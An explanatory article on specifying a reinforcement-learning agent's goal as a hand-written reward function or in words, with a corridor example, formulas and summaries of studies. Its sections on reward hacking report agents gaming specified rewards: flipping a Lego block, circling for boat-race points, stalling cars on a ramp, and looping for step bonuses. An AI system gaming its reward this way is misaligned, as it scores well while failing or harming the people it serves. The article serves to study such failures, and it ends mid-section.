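# Specifying an agent's goal in words or as a reward function

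## What a goal, a reward and progress are

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with making decisions in sequence. A program acts, observes the result, and acts again, and its designer judges it by the outcome of the whole run. Before the run starts, the designer has to specify its goal, either by writing a function that scores every situation or by writing a sentence, such as "fetch the red key", for another component to interpret. Either way, the program tries to maximize a number, which can be a wrong measure of what the designer wants.

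### The agent and its reward

The *agent* is the program that makes the decisions, and its *environment* is everything it acts on. At each moment the environment is in some *state*, the agent picks an *action*, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

A corridor of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10, can serve as an example. The agent starts in cell 5, with a red key in cell 10 and a blue key in cell 0. The state is the cell where the agent stands, the actions are a step left and a step right, and "always step right" is a policy. Somebody asks for one of the two keys. Reaching the requested key gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. The episode (one run from start to finish) ends at either key, so an agent that reaches the wrong one gets no reward and can't turn back.

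Those payments make up a *reward function*, a rule that gives each situation or action a number. The agent is not after the largest reward on the next step. It tries to maximise the *return*, which adds up all the rewards still to come and gives less weight to the later ones. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the return from time t as

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

where r_t is the reward for the action at time t, and γ, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1. In the corridor γ is 0.9. A reward on the very next step counts in full, a reward one step later counts for 0.9 of its size, and so on, which makes a key on the k-th step worth 0.9^(k−1). Conventions differ by one factor here: Murphy's own illustration, a reward of 1 reached in 15 steps at γ = 0.99, comes out at 0.99^15, or about 0.86, where the formula would give 0.99^14. The corridor follows the formula.

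γ can be read as the chance that the run continues after each step, so 0.9 means a one-in-ten risk of stopping each time. Murphy shows its effect in a smaller corridor, a row of five cells with an exit at each end, only one of which gives a reward. With γ = 0, only the next step's reward counts, so the agent has a reason to prefer one direction only when it is beside the rewarding exit. With γ = 1, an agent in the middle cell has no reason to hurry, because it can wander and still collect the full reward. With γ = 0.9, the shortest path to the reward is best.

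An *optimal policy* has an expected return at least as high as any other policy's from every starting state. The return is "expected" because many environments involve chance, though the corridor does not. A policy is optimal only for a particular reward function. Changing the numbers can make a different policy optimal, and a good learning algorithm will then find that one instead. The *intended reward* is the reward function that captures what the designer wants, and the *specified reward* is the one the agent is given to maximise. If the designer wants the red key but attaches the 1 to cell 0, the two rewards are at opposite ends of the corridor, and the agent learns only from the specified one.

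### What "goal" means

The word "goal" has two uses in this field, as *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out. It can mean maximising return, or it can mean a concrete accomplishment, such as grasping a spoon or getting to the refrigerator. The reward hypothesis, which the researcher Richard Sutton put forward in 2004, connects the two. It states that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. If that held without exception, any goal a person could put in a sentence would have a matching reward function, and choosing between words and a reward function would be a matter of convenience. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the requirements that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without affirming or refuting it outright.

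In most of the literature, reward depends on the current state and action, or on the latest change of state, which also creates a practical problem. Murphy gives the example of an agent in the video game Minecraft told to shear a sheep for its wool. A single frame of the game may not show whether the agent has done this, so one team used a reward model that takes the last several frames together as input.

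When comparing sentences to scores, it is useful to take "goal" in its concrete sense, as the set of situations that would count as success. There are usually many of them. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) uses the instruction "build an L-like shape from red blocks". The L can be anywhere on the grid and face any direction, and the positions of the blue blocks don't matter. *Goal interpretation* means working out that set of situations from the sentence.

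### Two questions in one number

The simplest reward for a goal is 1 if the agent has reached it and 0 otherwise. That settles which situations count as success and leaves all the others tied at zero. It also makes learning slow, since the agent gets no feedback until it stumbles on success. A graded reward helps, but it has to answer a further question, namely how near the agent is. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, write such a reward in a form that keeps the two questions apart:

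R(s, g) = 1 − distance(s, φ(g))

Here, s is the current state, g is the sentence, and φ (phi) is a function that turns the sentence into a goal state. The agent has succeeded when the distance between s and φ(g) is close enough to zero. If many states would satisfy the sentence, φ(g) can be the set of all those states, and the distance can be measured from s to the nearest one.

In the corridor, distance is measured in cells and divided by 10 so that R stays between 0 and 1. The agent stands in cell 7 and is asked for the red key. If φ returns cell 10, the distance is 0.3 and R is 0.7. If φ returns cell 0, the distance is 0.7 and R is 0.3. That distance is accurate, but it is measured to the wrong key. This is a *misread goal*, an error in φ that makes the wrong situations count as success. R is also 0.3 if φ correctly returns cell 10 but the component that estimates distance puts the agent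 seven cells away instead of three. This is a *progress error*, where the goal is right but the *progress estimate*, the estimate of how close the agent is to the goal, is wrong.

So a misread goal and a faulty estimator can produce the same score in the same cell. At least in this case, one step to the right distinguishes them. The score drops to 0.2 if the goal was misread, but rises to 0.4 if the estimator is always four cells too pessimistic, so in the second case the agent still has reason to keep walking towards the red key. An estimator with less regular errors could also lead the agent in the wrong direction.

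Most real systems are less tidy than the formula. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reward models for robots, treats detecting success as usually a yes-or-no judgement and estimating progress as harder, because the model must place the current observation within a longer task. The survey notes that the same camera image can represent different amounts of progress in different tasks, so a progress estimate is meaningless without a specified goal. It also notes that progress can depend on what happened earlier, including whether the robot has undone its own work, and a distance measured from the current image alone may miss this.

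Many systems also have no separate φ to inspect. A vision-language model, which has learned from images and text together, can turn a picture into one list of numbers and a sentence into another. The reward is how closely the two lists point in the same direction. A low score might mean that the model represents the goal wrongly or that it measures the scene's progress toward the goal wrongly. These are different errors, but neither is located in a single part of the model.

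How the number is used also matters. Shen and colleagues used theirs to rank candidate actions. Such a number can also be used for *reward shaping*, which gives extra reward for intermediate steps to speed up learning. The risk is that the extra reward becomes worth pursuing for its own sake. Murphy describes a soccer-playing agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and so might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Shaping can change the optimal policy unless it is "potential-based", a particular form that leaves the policy unchanged.

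### High scores without success

*Reward hacking*, also called specification gaming, is scoring highly on the specified reward without doing what the designer intended. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, give an example from a Lego-stacking task. The designers wanted the agent to put a red block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks.

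The learning algorithm worked correctly in that case. A weaker one might have missed the flip and ended up closer to what the designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues therefore argue that correct specification can matter more as algorithms improve.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts the cases into two overlapping groups. In some, the reward is flawed and needs rewriting, as with the Lego blocks. In others, the reward is reasonable but the environment has a flaw the agent can exploit, as when a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Those cases require fixing the environment's bugs or enforcing its unstated rules. The boundary between the groups is fuzzy because the reward and the environment together define the task.

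Formal definitions are stricter, and they differ from one another. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls a proxy (an imperfect stand-in for the true reward) unhackable if raising the expected return on the proxy can never lower the expected return on the true reward. If the agent may use any policy, including those that choose at random, a pair of reward functions can meet this condition only when one of them is constant, and a constant reward gives no guidance. If the agent is restricted to a finite set of policies, useful unhackable pairs exist.

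*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as occurring when an agent that optimises the proxy does worse on the true reward than a base policy does. In its traffic example, the true reward is the negative of the total commute time of all vehicles, and the base policy is typical human driving. Under this definition, an agent that exploited a loophole but still achieved a lower total commute time than human drivers would not be reward hacking.

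Under the plain definition, a misread goal can lead to reward hacking, just as a badly built bonus can, provided the designer wanted something else. The definition requires no base policy and describes a result, whatever its cause. For example, an agent that mistakes "red" for "blue" and walks to cell 0 earns the full specified reward but brings back the wrong key.

### Where the question came from

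The worry began with rewards that people wrote by hand or took from a game's score. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where points come from hitting targets along the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, despite catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way. From about 2018 researchers tried to let language supply the reward instead. Bahdanau and colleagues noted that rewarding an agent for following instructions normally takes a hand-coded interpreter for the whole instruction language, which is onerous at best. They instead trained a model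 on examples of completed instructions to learn what should be done, while the policy learned how to do it. In *From Language to Goals*, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) also turned commands into reward functions, arguing that good rewards are hard to engineer and that people can tell each other what they want simply by describing it. By 2026 most progress reward models for robots took their goal in words, according to Zhang and colleagues.

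Errors are still possible when a goal is given in language, but some of them now arise in φ rather than in the designer's function. This raises the question of which part most needs to be right. The claim to test is that misreading the goal can matter more than misjudging progress. An agent that judges distance poorly may take longer to reach the right key, whereas an agent with the wrong key in mind will go straight to the wrong place. The older examples do not clearly support this claim. The Lego reward described the wrong outcome, which is close to a misread goal. But Krakovna and colleagues class the boat race as badly designed shaping, a fault in the rewards given along the way, and that boat still never finished the race.

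"Matter more" also needs a definition. It could mean that one misread goal loses more intended reward than one progress error, or that misread goals cause more of the failures in practice. An error that loses a lot of reward can be rare, so one meaning can hold without the other. We can use the corridor to work out how much each error reduces the intended reward under stated assumptions. Measuring how often each error occurs takes experiments on real agents, for instance giving the agent the true goal and changing nothing else, as *IntentionNav* (2026) did with agents that had to find an object from an indirect request.

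## Choosing between words and a hand-written reward function

In the corridor, a reward function for the red key takes one line of code that returns 1 when the agent reaches cell 10. The designer has to know where the key is, and the program has to have access to the agent's position. The instruction "Fetch the red key" requires neither, and it still applies if somebody moves the key. But it requires a component that can distinguish a red key from a blue one, and the designer has to trust that component.

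| | A sentence | A hand-written reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Access to state variables | The writer needs none; the interpreter needs images or a description of the scene | The program must be able to read every quantity it scores |
| Designer's time | Seconds per goal, once somebody has built the interpreter | Often dozens of revisions, some with a training run each |
| Precision | Usually leaves speeds, forces and trade-offs unstated | Gives every trade-off an exact number |
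| Ambiguity | "Stay away" can refer to several objects | None in the code, which may still differ from the intention |
| Reuse on new tasks | New sentence, same interpreter | Usually new code, and old weights may not carry over |
| Ease of inspection | Anyone can read the sentence, but few can check what the interpreter made of it | A programmer can read the code, but the behaviour it favours is hard to foresee |
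| Where errors hide | In the interpreter, and in whatever the sentence left out | In missing terms, in the weights, and in how payments add up |

Hand-written rewards suit tasks that will run many times and whose success a program can already measure. A robot simulator, for example, holds every joint angle, so a program can use them to calculate the reward. Code and mathematics also fit. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes rewards for passing tests or giving the correct answer as common in the training of language models. A reward function can also set exact trade-offs, such as how much speed a robot should give up to limit the force it puts on a patient's arm.

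Words are the better choice when people can easily recognise success but can't easily compute it from sensor readings, when the tasks keep changing, or when the person asking can't program. They are riskier when a misreading could have serious consequences and nobody will check the agent's interpretation before it acts. A designer can also combine the two, for example by stating the goal in a sentence and hard-coding a limit on force.

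### Writing a reward by hand

A designer usually starts by rewarding success, then adds rewards for steps along the way, sets the size of each reward, and trains an agent to see what it does. Much of the evidence about this process comes from a 2023 paper, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, in which Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 people with a background in reinforcement learning design rewards for a small game called Hungry Thirsty. The game is a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. Participants chose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

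The simplest reward function gives 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise. Every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97% of the participants added other rewards. In robotics, slow learning is a better reason to add them. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for reward-design methods, gives yes-or-no completion flags as an example of rewards that can be too sparse. Rewarding only success also fails to penalize damage the agent does along the way.

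Intermediate payments can add up to more than the payment for success. Suppose the corridor's designer adds a bonus b for every step that ends in cell 8 or cell 9, to draw the agent towards the red key. An agent in cell 9 can step onto the key, collect 1 and end the episode. Or it can walk back and forth between the two bonus cells forever, which is worth

b + 0.9b + 0.81b + … = 10b

With b = 0.05, the loop is worth 0.5, so the agent takes the key. With b = 0.2, the loop is worth 2, so the best policy is never to take the key.

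Designers often miss this because they treat the numbers as scores for how good each situation is. Of the participants in Hungry Thirsty, 83% reasoned this way at some point, and only 30% remarked on how rewards add up. One participant decided that being hungry but not thirsty deserved 0.3, and the best policy under the resulting reward was to stand at the water and drink indefinitely. Another pointed out that a positive reward for this state would keep the agent at the water instead of sending it to look for food, but still submitted a reward function that assigned the state 0.5. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) defines a reward as misspecified when the policy the agent derives from it doesn't satisfy the user's expectations. Possible causes include false beliefs about the agent and people's limited ability to work out consequences.

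The size of each reward is a separate difficulty. The corridor's loop is worth b/(1 − γ), so it beats the key whenever b is larger than 1 − γ. The bonus of 0.05 was harmless at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.99 it makes the loop worth 5. Booth and colleagues found a similar sensitivity to the discount factor when they tested 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. They ranked the functions by true score at γ = 0.99 and again at γ = 0.8, and the two rankings were almost unrelated, with a Kendall's tau of 0.07 (1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones). Under one of the functions, the agent was free of hunger for about 6 steps in 200 at γ = 0.99 and about 47 at γ = 0.8.

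A reward function copied from a publication is of limited use without its discount factor. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found that only 1 of 10 publications on self-driving thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step.

Of 24 practitioners surveyed by Booth and colleagues, 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward. But a trial run can reveal these mistakes only under the conditions it tests. In Hungry Thirsty, a world of at most 36 cells, 83% of the trained participants submitted a reward that worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% submitted one that also worked when they were in opposite corners.

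Trial and error can also fit a reward to one learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final choice worked at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them (68%) had tried but not chosen a reward that did better with at least one of three standard algorithms. The threshold for "better" was low, about four extra hunger-free steps per episode, so the 68% figure may overstate the problem. But some of the differences were large. One participant tried a reward that gave about 28 hunger-free steps per episode under one algorithm and chose another that gave about 0.2.

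Choosing test environments more carefully helps reveal flaws in a draft reward. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that searches for environments likely to expose such flaws. In simulations, it did better than picking environments at random or picking the ones that looked hardest. In one environment that looked easy, a rather empty road with two human-driven vehicles, the draft reward led the autonomous car to crash.

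### Wrong weights and wrong measures

A flawed reward that works in testing may still fail with a more capable agent. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, a government's response to COVID, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents of different sizes on these rewards and measured how the true reward changed.

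Four of the nine flawed rewards combined the right quantities in the wrong proportions, and only one of these led to a drop in true reward as the agents grew. Four others replaced the intended quantity with a different one, and three of them led to a drop. The ninth measured traffic speed only near a merge, and it also led to a drop. These results support the idea that aiming at the wrong thing is worse than misjudging amounts, but only weakly, because the researchers constructed all nine cases themselves and a wrong weight isn't quite a progress error. One of the apparently harmless weightings, in Riverraid, did lower the true reward when training went on long enough.

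The traffic case shows how a substitute measure can go wrong. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller models merged the car they controlled onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger models stopped the car on the ramp so that the many cars on the highway didn't have to slow down. This raised the average speed, but the average commute got longer because the passengers on the ramp were stuck there.

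In four of the five harmful cases, the change came suddenly at some model size. A designer who ran trials with a small model would have seen acceptable behaviour and approved the reward. Checking that the flawed reward correlated with the true one would not have been enough either, because Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation in most of their settings, including some where reward hacking occurred.

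### Testing a reward before and after training

Recent work tries to find bad rewards without training an agent each time. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person who knows the task compares pairs of recorded runs and picks the better one in each. The reward function gives each run a return, which produces a second set of preferences over the same pairs. The coefficient measures how well the two sets agree:

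σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the reward function and the person agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward function, and Y is the number that tie only in the person's judgement. Complete agreement gives 1 and complete disagreement gives −1.

In a driving example from the same work, a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked has 0, and a crash has −50. A policy that drives safely nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so this reward function ranks it above staying parked. Someone who would rather stay parked than accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash agrees with the reward function on five of the six possible pairs of these four options, which gives a coefficient of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Each of the three original returns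 looks reasonable by itself, and the problem appears only when the risky policy is compared with staying parked. The crash would need a return below −90 to put that pair in the right order.

In a study with 11 practitioners, access to the coefficient raised by 41% the rate at which people selected a reward that trained agents well. In a later, harder test, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, 2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down between two flags. Everyone could see the returns of the recorded runs, and six people also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, against 20% for the other five. The groups were tiny and the standard errors were close to 20 percentage points, so the true size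 of the benefit is very uncertain. The work was still slow, with people adjusting the weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it.

The coefficient depends on which recorded runs are in the set. If none of them had shown a car stopped on the ramp, the traffic reward could have scored well and still led a large model to stop there.

Testing a policy after training can fail too, because somebody has to write the reward that grades it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six methods that automate the cycle of proposing a reward, training on it and revising it, with language models writing the reward code. On a set of simulated humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reference reward, but two of the researchers watched the resulting behaviour and judged all nine unnatural. To rule out a quirk of the training,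 the researchers scripted one policy that hopped while facing backwards and another that rocked in place, and both earned a comparable reward. In a caregiving simulation, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

The study is small, with only two raters, both involved in the research. However, hopping backwards is clearly not walking, and the force figure doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The researchers also found inaccurate task descriptions, so goals written in words need testing too.

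### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

A *Markov* reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no such reward can express certain tasks. One example is moving around a grid always in the same direction, whichever direction that is, when the state is just the agent's position. No Markov reward makes "always left", "always right", "always up" and "always down" all better than every other policy.

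Some goals can't be expressed as a reward function that depends only on the current state and action. Suppose an agent passes through state 1 and then state 2 whatever it does, chooses action A or B in each, and is supposed to choose a different action the second time. For A-then-B to earn more reward than A-then-A, B must earn more than A in state 2, but for B-then-A to earn more than B-then-B, A must earn more than B there. These conditions can't both hold, because the reward in state 2 can't depend on what the agent did in state 1.

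Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments and found that in nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching Markov reward. The share of sets without one grew as the policies within a set became less alike. For finite, fully known environments, they gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. They also showed that a reward cannot always be reused, because a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

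"Keep going the way you started" is easy to write. But if the interpreter turns it into a Markov reward over positions, that reward still can't express the instruction, because positions don't record the direction of the first step. If the state also includes that direction, the designer can reward each step that matches it.

A *reward machine* adds that memory in an organised way. It is a list of stages, with rules for which events lead from one stage to the next and what reward the agent gets in each. For the grid task, the first move would select one of four stages, "left", "right", "up" or "down", and the agent would then get a reward only for steps that matched the stage. The agent's state includes the current stage, so the reward is Markov again.

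*Linear temporal logic* does a similar job with formulas built from words like "always" and "eventually". If picking up a key didn't end the corridor episode, "fetch the blue key, then the red one" would become "eventually (blue key, and after that eventually red key)". Abel and colleagues mention both among the alternatives to the kinds of task they studied. Both are between code and prose, and they suit tasks whose steps have an order or that forbid something throughout. A reader can check the order directly. Somebody still has to define what counts as reaching the red key, and they can misread the goal when they do.

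### Treating the written reward as evidence

This suggests that an agent shouldn't take a written reward too literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a method based on this idea. In its example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on dirt and grass, and gives lava no penalty because she never thinks of it. A robot that maximises her reward in a new place with lava drives through it.

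Inverse reward design treats the written function as a clue about the intended one, and assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well *where they tested them*. As a formula,

P(written weights | intended weights, test environment) ∝ exp(β × expected intended reward)

where the expectation is over what a robot would do in the test environment if it followed the written weights, and β says how good a designer the person is. Bayes' rule then turns this around and gives a probability for each possible set of intended weights.

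The intended reward is the sum of each terrain's amount multiplied by its weight. No test run contained lava, so its weight was always multiplied by zero, and any value fits the evidence equally well. The robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start, and if its planner avoids risk, it goes around the lava. The method also handles two sensors that always agreed during testing but disagree later. The designer's reward happened to use one of them, but the tests gave no reason to prefer it, so the robot heads for a target that both sensors recognise.

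A robot this cautious about the unfamiliar will also avoid harmless shortcuts. It needs a model of the conditions in which the designer worked, and the exact calculation requires solving a planning problem for every reward she might have written, so in practice the method uses approximations. The Hungry Thirsty results partly support the method. Many experts wrote rewards that worked in some layouts and failed in others, as the method assumes. But 17% wrote rewards that failed even in the easiest layouts, and in those cases assuming a reasonably competent designer would mislead the robot.

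*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for inferring the missing preferences from the current state of a room, since the people living there have already arranged it to suit themselves. If a fragile vase stands intact in the middle of a busy room, they have probably been walking around it. For each reward function the person might have, the method calculates how likely the room would be to end up in its current state if the person had acted on that function, summing over all the ways the past might have gone. It then adds the best-fitting function to the reward that the designer specified.

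In small simulated rooms, a robot that used the method went around a vase nobody had told it to protect. It also picked apples, even though its specified reward was zero, because apples in a basket suggested that the person wanted them there. A simpler rule that penalised any change from the initial state did worse with a toy train running around a track, because the robot immediately broke the train to keep it in the same place.

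The method failed when the vase was far from the person's usual route. An intact vase there is no evidence that anyone took care to avoid it, so the robot walked through it on the way to its goal. The researchers also gave the robot a hand-coded list of features and full knowledge of how the environment works, which a robot in a real house would not have. The method can fill a gap in the goal only if the person's past behaviour gives evidence about it.

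### Instructions, descriptions and demonstrations

A goal in words can be an *instruction*, which tells the agent what to do, or a *description*, which gives part of the reward function. "Go right" is an instruction, and "Red keys are valuable and blue ones aren't" is a description. In the corridor, both lead the agent to cell 10. If somebody swaps the keys, "Go right" leads it to the blue key, but the description still leads it to the red one. "Fetch the red key" is also an instruction in the broad sense, but it still works after the swap because it names an outcome.

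Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, worked out when each kind of sentence helps more. Their setting is mushroom picking. Each mushroom's value depends on its colour and pattern, a guide knows the values, and a tourist has to choose from a patch of three. The guide may make one remark, and the tourist then visits H patches in all, of which the guide can see only the first. The value of the remark is

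(1/H) × reward in the visible patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in an unknown patch

When H = 1, only the visible patch counts, so naming the best mushroom is ideal. When H = 4, the unknown patches make up three quarters of the total. Naming one mushroom doesn't help in patches where it doesn't grow, but a description such as "green is good" applies everywhere. Instructions are therefore better under close supervision, and descriptions are better when the agent will work alone in situations the speaker can't foresee.

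People behaved much as the theory predicted. In an experiment with 99 participants and 2,772 remarks, nearly everyone used both instructions and descriptions, favouring instructions when the tourist had one patch to visit and descriptions when there were more. A listener that also took into account why the guide had chosen a remark, much as inverse reward design does with a written function, earned an average of 0.94 in future patches, against 0.79 for one that interpreted the words literally. The experiment favoured language in some ways, because participants chose remarks from menus, the listener was given the meaning of every word, and each decision was a single choice with no planning.

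Real requests can be vaguer than "green is good". *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) combines words with demonstrations so that each can make up for what the other lacks. In the paper's example, a robot arm carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. Someone guides it along a curved path and says "Stay away". The path alone could mean that the person dislikes the laptop, likes having the mug nearby, or prefers curves, and the words alone don't specify what to stay away from.

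The method first gives a language model the sentence, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points, and asks for a clearer instruction that would explain why the paths differ. Here that might be "Stay away from the laptop". A language model then marks which of the 19 numbers in the robot's state matter for the clarified instruction, in this case the positions of the laptop and the robot's hand. During training, the method adds random noise to each number marked irrelevant and penalises the reward model if its output changes. The reward model thus learns to ignore the table without losing access to it. Deleting the irrelevant numbers would be simpler, but one wrong mark could then remove information the robot needs.

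Hwang and colleagues report up to 15% better performance than earlier methods that learn rewards from language and demonstrations, with up to 4.7 times less data. The simulated preferences were combinations of five features, such as distance from the laptop and the angle of the mug, so there were far fewer possible meanings than in ordinary speech. Ambiguity remains when a path avoids several objects at once. The language model then returns every reading that fits, and the reward model trains on all of them, including any the person didn't mean.

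## Turning a sentence into a reward

If a user types "Fetch the red key" and there is no hand-written reward function for that goal, another component has to compute the reward that the agent maximises. Researchers have developed five main ways to do this, which differ in what interprets the goal and what measures progress toward it.

| Route | What interprets the goal | What measures progress |
|---|---|---|
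| Writing reward code | The language model, when it writes the test for success | The code's payments for intermediate steps |
| Scoring an image against the sentence | The model that turns the sentence into a list of numbers | The similarity between that list and the image's list |
| Comparing situations | The vision-language model, when it picks the better of two images | The distance from the current image to the top-rated one |
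| Predicting progress from video | One trained model, from the video and instruction together | The same model |
| Planning toward an internal goal | The component that links sentences to the agent's internal states | The distance to a predicted goal state, or only a yes-or-no test |

Most of the experiments use short, plain instructions such as "open the drawer", so they show more about whether a method estimates progress correctly than about whether it interprets the goal correctly. A method that does well on them could still misinterpret a vaguer request.

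### Writing the reward as code

In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave the language model GPT-4 an instruction such as "push the chair to the marked position", along with a Python description of the robot, the objects and the available functions. GPT-4 wrote a reward function that gave reward for intermediate steps as well as for success. A program ran the code and returned any error messages to GPT-4 for correction. A standard learning algorithm then used the reward function to train an agent. On 13 of 17 robot manipulation tasks, the generated rewards worked about as well as or better than rewards written by experts.

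Xie and colleagues also checked by hand 200 generated functions that had not yet been corrected using error messages. Ten of the 100 that GPT-4 wrote with a worked example in the prompt were faulty, as were 13 of the 100 it wrote without one. The researchers report that 30% of the faults were syntax or array-shape errors, which matches the first group (3 of 10) better than the second (3 of 13). In the rest, GPT-4 had chosen the wrong function or attribute, such as a property the object didn't have.

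The audit counted code as correct if it ran without an error, so a function that rewarded the wrong key would have passed if it ran. People found errors of that sort by watching the trained robots. A simulated four-legged robot told to "lie down" did so the wrong way up, because the instruction hadn't specified which side should face the ground. The user pointed this out in a sentence, GPT-4 rewrote the reward, and the retrained robot lay down as the user wanted.

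Another robot had to put one cube on top of another and let go. The generated code tested for success and gave a reward of 5 for it. It also gave up to 3 on every step while the gripper held the cube in place, but nothing for starting to loosen the grip, so the robot stacked the cube and kept hold of it. The goal was right in this case, but the intermediate rewards were wrong. With two rounds of feedback, the success rate rose from zero to nearly 100% in the runs whose first prompt included a worked example.

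*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human viewer with a search. GPT-4 received the simulator's source code and wrote 16 reward functions at a time. The researchers trained an agent on each and scored it on the task's true measure of success. GPT-4 then received the best function, with a summary of how the value of each term had changed during training, and wrote 16 new versions. Five independent runs of five rounds each produced 400 functions per task. The final rewards beat experts' rewards on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

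The search selected reward functions using the true score, so there was a check on the goal besides the sentence. In the corridor, a function that rewarded the blue key would produce an agent with a true score of zero, and the search would discard that function. But this protection requires a program that can already recognise success, which a user who has only a sentence doesn't have.

Work on this approach continued in 2026, much of it aimed at improving the search and reducing the computation it needs. *RF-Agent* (2026) organises the candidate functions as a tree, although it still needs many training runs. *MLREF* (2026) reuses modules of reward code. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, 2026) also reuses pieces of code and tunes the separate terms of a reward to reduce the number of evaluations.

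Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied why generated rewards go wrong. One of their tasks, DoorKey, is a small grid world where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. With a reward only for success, the agent succeeded in 2.3% of episodes late in training. With a single reward function written by the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, the average was 58.3%, but the functions ranged from nearly useless to nearly perfect. The researchers estimate that about 96% of the variation came from which function the model wrote, and very little from luck in training.

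Two faults kept recurring. In *reward flooding*, small rewards for every step outweigh the reward for success. One function gave 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, succeeding only about 5% of the time. The corridor's bonus loop was the same mistake. The other fault was misunderstanding the environment or its programming interface, for example by using the wrong number for an action. Once the prompt described the whole interface, the researchers' checks found no more invalid actions or undocumented fields.

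Wang and colleagues then tried to repair the functions automatically. After a short training run, a program compared the agent's reward with its success rate. If the reward was high but the success rate was low, the program sent a warning to the language model, which rewrote the function, up to three times. Success on DoorKey rose to 97.6%.

The warnings may account for little of the improvement, because the rewriting prompts also listed common faults to avoid. When Wang and colleagues put the same list and a full description of the interface into the first prompt, rewriting gave no statistically significant gain in any of six comparisons, across three language models and two tasks. The warnings could also be wrong. In a small test on a harder task, average success was 71% with the full set of warnings and 100% without the reward-hacking warning.

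When a language model writes the reward code, the rewards for progress seem more likely to fail than the test for success, provided that the goal is clear and the code can read the right variables. The test is often a line or two that a programmer can check, but the combined effect of the progress rewards is as hard to predict as it is when a person writes the code.

### Scoring an image against the sentence

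Code needs variables such as the key's position, and a robot with only a camera may not have them. An alternative is to compare the camera image with the sentence, using a vision-language model's list of numbers for each. VLM-RM, a method that Rocamonde and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this with CLIP, a model that learned from images and their captions:

R(s) = cos(f_I(s), f_T(g))

Here f_I(s) is the list for the current image, f_T(g) is the list for the goal sentence, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

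Many details in an image, such as the colour of the floor, have nothing to do with the task. VLM-RM can reduce their influence with a baseline, a neutral second sentence such as "a robot in a corridor". The lists for the neutral sentence and the goal sentence define a line. The method moves the image's list partly or wholly onto that line before comparing it with the goal, so features unrelated to the difference between the two sentences count for less.

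Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, use the first image of the episode as the baseline instead:

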